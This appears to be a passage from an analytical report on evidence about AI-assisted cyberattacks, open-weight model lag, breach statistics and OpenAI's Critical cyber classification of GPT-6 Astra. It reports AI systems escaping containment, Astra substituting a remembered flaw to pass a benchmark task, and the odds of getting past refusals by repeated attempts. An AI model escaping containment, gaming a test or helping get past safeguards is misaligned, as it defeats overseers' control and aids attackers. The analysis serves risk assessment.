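A report may also support a weaker claim than the one people use it for. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, a malicious program linked to the Russian group APT28. The program sent written descriptions of tasks to an open-weight model and ran the commands that came back. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, a researcher at MITRE, where a team had been testing models' hacking skill for a year, said the case showed that what they were evaluating was "no longer sci-fi". But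 he called LameHug fairly primitive and said people had scripted all of its control. LameHug is good evidence that a state's hackers were trying out language models, but hardly any evidence that agents could run an intrusion, because such a program was about as likely to appear whether or not they could.

### When an absence of reports counts

A lack of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none are happening when somebody would be more likely to notice and publish them. In another invented example, there is an even chance that a certain kind of AI-run attack is happening, and nobody would report one falsely. If investigators would have a 90 per cent chance of finding and publishing such attacks, a year without reports should lower the probability that they are happening from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. If investigators would have only a 10 per cent chance, a year without reports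 should lower it to about 47 per cent.

Attacks are probably easier to detect when they use some models than when they use others. Anthropic keeps records of what Claude's users do and has repeatedly published cases, while nobody has such records for a private copy of DeepSeek. A year without reports of one kind of attack using Claude would therefore be fairly informative, but a year without such reports about DeepSeek would mean little, especially since attackers have a reason to prefer the private copy for their most serious work.

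Counts of known cases have the same problem. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* lists seven confirmed incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, including some in which AI systems escaped containment rather than being used by an attacker. This small count is a minimum, and later reports on ARTEX described misuse going back to August.

### How far open-weight models trail

If attackers aren't using the strongest models because access to them is restricted, the delay before a comparable open-weight model appears matters a great deal. AISI estimated this delay by matching an open-weight model to a roughly equal closed one and counting the months between their releases.

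| Open-weight model | Isolated tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI concluded that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate fits GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model when AISI ran the tests. But DeepSeek V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind on the range, since it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

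Soon afterwards, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July 2026. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32 in The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten runs. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, whereas the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards.

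The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent, with credit for partial progress. But Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3's lag therefore depends on the measure. Its average progress through The Last Ones was about level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. Measured by the first completed run, it was only about three months behind Claude Mythos Preview, although one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2 to 40 per cent. It had not started to catch up on complete browser exploits. Moonshot later released the model's weights, as TechInformed confirms.

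Attackers can gain a tested skill once an open-weight model has it and somebody has built a scaffold they like. The scaffold may take very little time. ARTEX appeared in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it by August. If a 4-to-7-month delay also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, a comparable open-weight model would appear between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the NCSC, expects one during 2027, according to Help Net Security.

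These dates could be too early or too late. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench are a reason to doubt that they will. Developers could also stop publishing their best models' weights. But an attacker who gets past a closed model's safeguards does not have to wait for an open-weight one. AISI calls the delay preparation time for defenders, but it only helps those who can use the closed models or install fixes before the skill spreads.

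### What breach statistics can show

If agents were already causing a large share of break-ins, annual breach counts might show it even if investigators missed the AI's role in individual cases. The best-known count is the *Data Breach Investigations Report* from the telecoms company Verizon. Its 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so it ends before almost all the agent-run attacks described above.

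Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that 31 per cent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was a more common way in than stolen login details. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, exploitation rose from 20 per cent in the previous edition, while stolen login details fell from 22 per cent to 13.

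Verizon's announcement links the rise to AI, which it says has cut the time attackers need to exploit known flaws from months to hours. But according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers thought the rise was due more to organisations falling behind with security updates than to attackers' use of AI.

Verizon's figure of 31 per cent counts every breach in which hackers exploited a vulnerability, whether or not they used AI. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* wrongly said that AI had helped them in all of these breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, made the same mistake in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026).

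The total number of breaches is also a poor measure of AI's effect. According to SecurityWeek, Verizon's 2026 breach report counted over 22,000 confirmed breaches, nearly double the previous year's 12,195. Verizon compiles its figures from many organisations' records, so the total can rise because it has more records as well as because there were more breaches.

Verizon also worked with Anthropic on a section about 793 people or groups whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing Claude. The blog jcmunera.pages.dev reports that the median user asked for help with about 15 distinct attack techniques. This describes what known misusers wanted from one company's model, but doesn't show how many of the 22,000 breaches involved AI. Because Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers almost the same period, the two should not count as separate evidence.

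Mandiant's figures give a reason to doubt that AI explains Verizon's new ranking. Attackers got in through exploits in 32 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, which is close to Verizon's figure, but exploits had been the most common way in for six years running, since before ChatGPT was released.

Speed is also a poor sign that attackers used AI. In 2022, criminals who had broken into a network typically took more than 8 hours to hand it over to another group, such as a ransomware gang. By 2025, the median was 22 seconds. Kutscher attributes the change to better cooperation, with the first group installing the second group's tools during the original break-in, so the speedup apparently didn't require AI.

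Mandiant also estimates that attackers exploited flaws, on average, seven days before a fix was released. A few very early exploits could produce that average. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the fix and one flaw 115 days before it, the mean would still be seven days before the fix. Attackers also used zero-days long before language models could help find them. In its forecast of AI's effects up to 2027, NCSC said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that it expected AI to shorten it further.

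Mandiant also reported that email phishing fell to 6 per cent of intrusions in 2025, even though models write convincing phishing emails, while phishing by telephone rose to 11 per cent. The median time that an intruder spent in a network before anybody noticed rose from 11 to 14 days, although faster attacks should shorten it. These figures don't rule out an effect from AI, because better email filters could have outweighed better emails, and long espionage cases push up the median.

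To separate AI from other causes, investigators would have to record whether they found evidence of AI use, looked and found none, or could not tell. Analysts could then at least calculate the minimum and maximum share of incidents that involved AI. They could also check whether exploitation rose faster after capable open-weight models and ARTEX appeared. If Verizon's 2027 edition covers the same months of the year as the last one, it will include the first three months of known ARTEX attacks.

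### The dispute over exaggeration

AISI argues that tests understate the danger. After the results from the Zero Energy range, it said the Astra models were probably more capable than its published findings showed, Engadget reports. AISI's wrong forecast for that range supports its case a little, since professional test builders had underestimated the models.

The best reply is that showing a model has at least a certain level of skill doesn't establish a minimum level of harm. AISI partly agrees. In a passage Mathur quotes, it says an attacker would still have to use the model's skill to gain initial access to a network and then avoid or outpace its defenders, and that public models also have safeguards and monitoring. The reply is much weaker for organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks.

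Kutscher makes a broader sceptical case than Kevin Beaumont and the other critics of Anthropic's espionage report, writing that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Mandiant's owner sells AI products and protection against attacks, so it would gain if customers believed that AI was behind the breaches. Kutscher's statement deserves more trust because it goes against that interest. But Kutscher was describing 2025, and ARTEX did not exist until July 2026.

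Richard Horne, the head of NCSC, said in April 2026 that AI was not yet a national security threat because the new models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more vulnerabilities. Clarke, in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*, also reports that Horne called the models warning shots and wanted organisations to improve their defences with "10 times urgency". The best answer to his argument about new attacks is in CISA's alert. CISA agrees that the methods are old, but the incidents it describes are still serious because attackers can now use those methods against many more organisations.

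Irregular objects that people on both sides of the dispute dismiss test results as artificial and incidents as anecdotal. It thinks the two should be read together. That is right when they concern the same ability, but a cyber range that GPT-6 Astra solved and a theft that someone carried out with DeepSeek don't confirm each other. Irregular concluded that attackers' use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, even though the model failed against fully hardened targets.

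Haigh takes a middle position. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British organisations' networks on their own, given the security practices NCSC commonly sees. He does not say how large a share, and it can't be estimated from the Zero Energy test, because one simulated network is not a sample of real ones. He also says the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

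## How results become decisions

Before these disputes are settled, developers have to decide whether to release a new model, restrict it or hold it back. Their choice depends on what they think the test results mean. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra is unusually well documented, because the company had published its rules sixteen months earlier and explained most of its steps in public.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

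OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is about severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two levels for cyber skill. A model is High if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

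- "without human intervention", it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets"

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

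OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for expert or outside testing. The group then applies "holistic judgment" to all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. Using judgment is sensible given how much a score can mislead, but it means that an outsider with every score still could not work out the model's classification.

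*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also warns that AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording leaves some room for that, since the words "including by" present automation as one possibility among others.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI was already classifying models as a precaution in 2025. Its models solved 27 per cent of capture-the-flag tasks in August and 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High cybersecurity risk.

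On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and used monitoring software to check everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work being monitored. Some of that summer's other delays, including a two-week pause in training, were a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

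On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave more of the evidence two days later.

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 100% | Astra may have remembered some of the flaws |
| OpenAI's newer version: 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended | Many more working exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol; two zero-days used | OpenAI built and ran the test |
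| Attack on a browser, supervised by experts | Control of the computer after 29 hours; the official release fell after 12 more | One unnamed product |
| Attack on an operating system, supervised by experts | From ordinary user to full control within 12 hours | One unnamed product |

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the least convincing of these results. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI had retired the two tests it used for the High level (its own capture-the-flag tasks and CVE-Bench) because its models scored near the maximum on them. The classification therefore depended heavily on the two attacks that experts supervised.

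### The words that carry the judgement

OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met, but its plain-language summary follows the first, on zero-day exploits.

The word "many" is an extrapolation, because the system card describes only one browser and one operating system in any detail. Irregular found further flaws in phones and databases, and Astra broke into 10 of 22 programs in an internal test, nearly all through zero-days. But OpenAI built that test around software that the company does not rely on as its main protection, so those ten are poor examples of hardened critical systems. The extrapolation is still reasonable, because popular browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected software, and a model that can break both can probably break other systems.

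After Astra's first success, the experts discovered that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release. It succeeded again, which is much better evidence that it can attack a hardened target. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but its hardest group had only seven challenges. A model with a one-in-four chance at each would fail all seven about 13 per cent of the time (0.75⁷). OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no internet access. The two results can both be right, but the evidence that Astra can attack hardened targets comes mainly from OpenAI's own work.

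The published account of the tests supports the phrase "without human intervention", at least for these two products. The experts could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Their request to attack the official release was a kind of intervention, but it corrected a mistake in the testers' set-up and gave no help with the hacking. OpenAI's summary uses a looser phrase, "without a person guiding each step", which would also fit a model that needed guidance at a few steps.

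### Precaution and finding

The August and September statements led to overlapping controls but are different kinds of evidence. "Cannot rule out", the August wording, means that the tests had not shown Astra to be below the threshold. Either strong results or weak tests can lead to that position. A developer whose tests are all saturated could not rule out the next level for any new model, and could no longer make the inability argument described earlier. The September statement is a claim that the ability is present, which evidence could disprove.

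News reports often leave out this distinction. OpenAI describes a model it released in February 2026 as the first it "treated as" High, so a count of its High models can include models that have not been shown to have High abilities.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development. In August it had made no Critical finding, and it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. By the time it did make one, it judged its safeguards sufficient, but *Path to Astra* gives no pass mark that would let an outsider check that judgement. OpenAI also said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and it used the 2025 wording for the September finding.

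### Restricting the ability or the customers

OpenAI released Astra widely on 3 September but held back its most advanced cyber skills. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws but would not create exploits. A small group of testers had fuller access first, and approved defenders were to get it later through a programme called Daybreak.

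This approach depends on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one would get past the refusals about 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This overstates the risk for the public service, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult requests and also uses separate filters and closes accounts, but it shows why refusals alone would not be enough.

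In April 2026, Anthropic had instead limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The project was meant to give some of the largest technology companies a head start on fixing flaws, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. The British minister Liz Kendall wrote in an open letter that month that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. Restricting the customers avoids relying on the model to refuse harmful requests, but the developer has to trust every customer and every customer's security.

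Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, had no formal cyber threshold in its 2025 versions. It set thresholds for help with biological and similar weapons and for automated AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an ability to keep assessing. A company can restrict a model without a threshold, but publishing one lets outsiders compare the stated trigger for the restriction with the evidence.

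Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets a cyber threshold at the point where a model's help with high-impact attacks would be enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds" so it knows when a model may be getting close. This separates precaution from a finding that a model has reached the threshold more clearly than OpenAI's two levels do. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by uplift, or how much a model adds to what attackers can do, whereas OpenAI defines its Critical level by what the model can do. Uplift is closer to what matters but harder to test, because it requires an estimate of what attackers would achieve without the model.

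### How the NCSC read Zero Energy

Governments have to judge what the same results mean for organisations that never chose to use the model. The NCSC's Haigh thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British networks, but he did not take Zero Energy as proof that AI could beat every hardened organisation or a capable security team.

These statements are compatible, because one is about every hardened organisation and the other is about some ordinary ones. Suppose an intruder's agent already has a foothold in 1,000 companies. In 300 of them, the network is no better protected than Zero Energy and nobody is watching it, and the agent takes control of 80 per cent, or 240. The other 700 have staff who respond to intrusions, and the agent takes control of only 5 per cent, or 35. That makes 275 companies, more than a quarter of the 1,000, although the agent nearly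 always fails against a competent security team.

AISI's test bears only on the success rate in the first group. To judge the size of that group, Haigh relied on the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The test doesn't measure the success rate in the second group. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but says this only helps if defenders react in time.

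Haigh's judgement of "perhaps likely" was enough to support his advice. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, remove unnecessary internet access and fix flaws within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he acknowledged none of this was new. An organisation that follows the advice is also better protected against human intruders, so it loses little if Haigh has overestimated the models.

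### The costs of the two errors

A developer can restrict a model that would have added little to attackers' abilities, or release one that adds a great deal. How sure it needs to be before restricting depends on the cost of each mistake. Let q be the probability that the model adds a great deal, L the cost of restricting it if it adds little, and G the net benefit of restricting it if it adds a great deal. Restriction is the better choice on average when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means when

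q > L / (L + G)

If G is 19 times L, a 5 per cent chance is enough to justify restriction. If the two are equal, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

Under the formula, different decisions also need different standards of proof. Extra monitoring is a fairly small burden, so a finding of "cannot rule out" can justify it. Stopping development is a much larger burden and needs stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is also greater.

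According to the commentary on OpenAI's framework, cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably be discovered first and the developer could then withdraw the model. That is a good argument for holding these models to a lower standard than open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The argument is weaker for a model that finds zero-days, because an attacker keeps the exploit after losing access to the model.

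Competition also matters, because restricting a model prevents less harm if a rival has already released an equally capable one. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards in that case, but only if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk, if it says so publicly, and if it remains more protective than the rival. Even with those conditions, the least careful developer has some influence on how strict other developers' safeguards are.

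### What defenders lose

The net benefit G must account for what defenders lose, because a model that is very good at finding flaws is useful to them too. Suppose L is 1, and restriction would prevent 19 units of harm by attackers but deprive defenders of 15 units of protection. G is then 4, and the probability needed to justify restriction rises from 5 to 20 per cent. If the lost protection outweighed the prevented harm, restriction would be wrong however dangerous the model was.

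Safeguards do hinder defenders, although nobody has measured the loss well. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said that the British government was using frontier AI models to find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

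Selective access is meant to keep most of the defensive benefit. The thirty-employee company does not search its own software for flaws, so it benefits if the makers of that software have the model and it installs their fixes, but not if its order system comes from a small supplier that was not invited. Kendall's letter warned that criminals would target ordinary companies of every size and go where defences were weakest, while Project Glasswing began with some of the largest. Giving large companies a head start also does little about weak passwords and careless settings, which no supplier can fix.

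### Developers who grade themselves

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Its Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a model warrants it and suitable testers are available. In a separate document on how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI (2026) says the framework remains the foundation.

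This arrangement has practical advantages. The developer has the unrestricted model and the computing power, and it can act quickly. OpenAI reached its August conclusion one evening and announced it the next day. But outsiders can also test a model before release, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Commercial interest could distort a classification in either direction, since a Critical label brings costly restrictions but also advertises a powerful product. Outside evidence has since tended to support OpenAI's assessment of Astra's abilities. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the models' behaviour on AISI's range supports the Critical classification. That evidence came three months after the release, and it does not show whether the cyber safeguards work, because AISI had switched them off.

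The objection is strongest against the judgement about safeguards, because that judgement allowed OpenAI to sell the model. OpenAI says that both its own staff and outsiders tried to break the safeguards. But it has published only a summary of the internal report its leadership relied on, leaving out details that could help attackers, and OpenAI itself made the final decision that the safeguards were sufficient.
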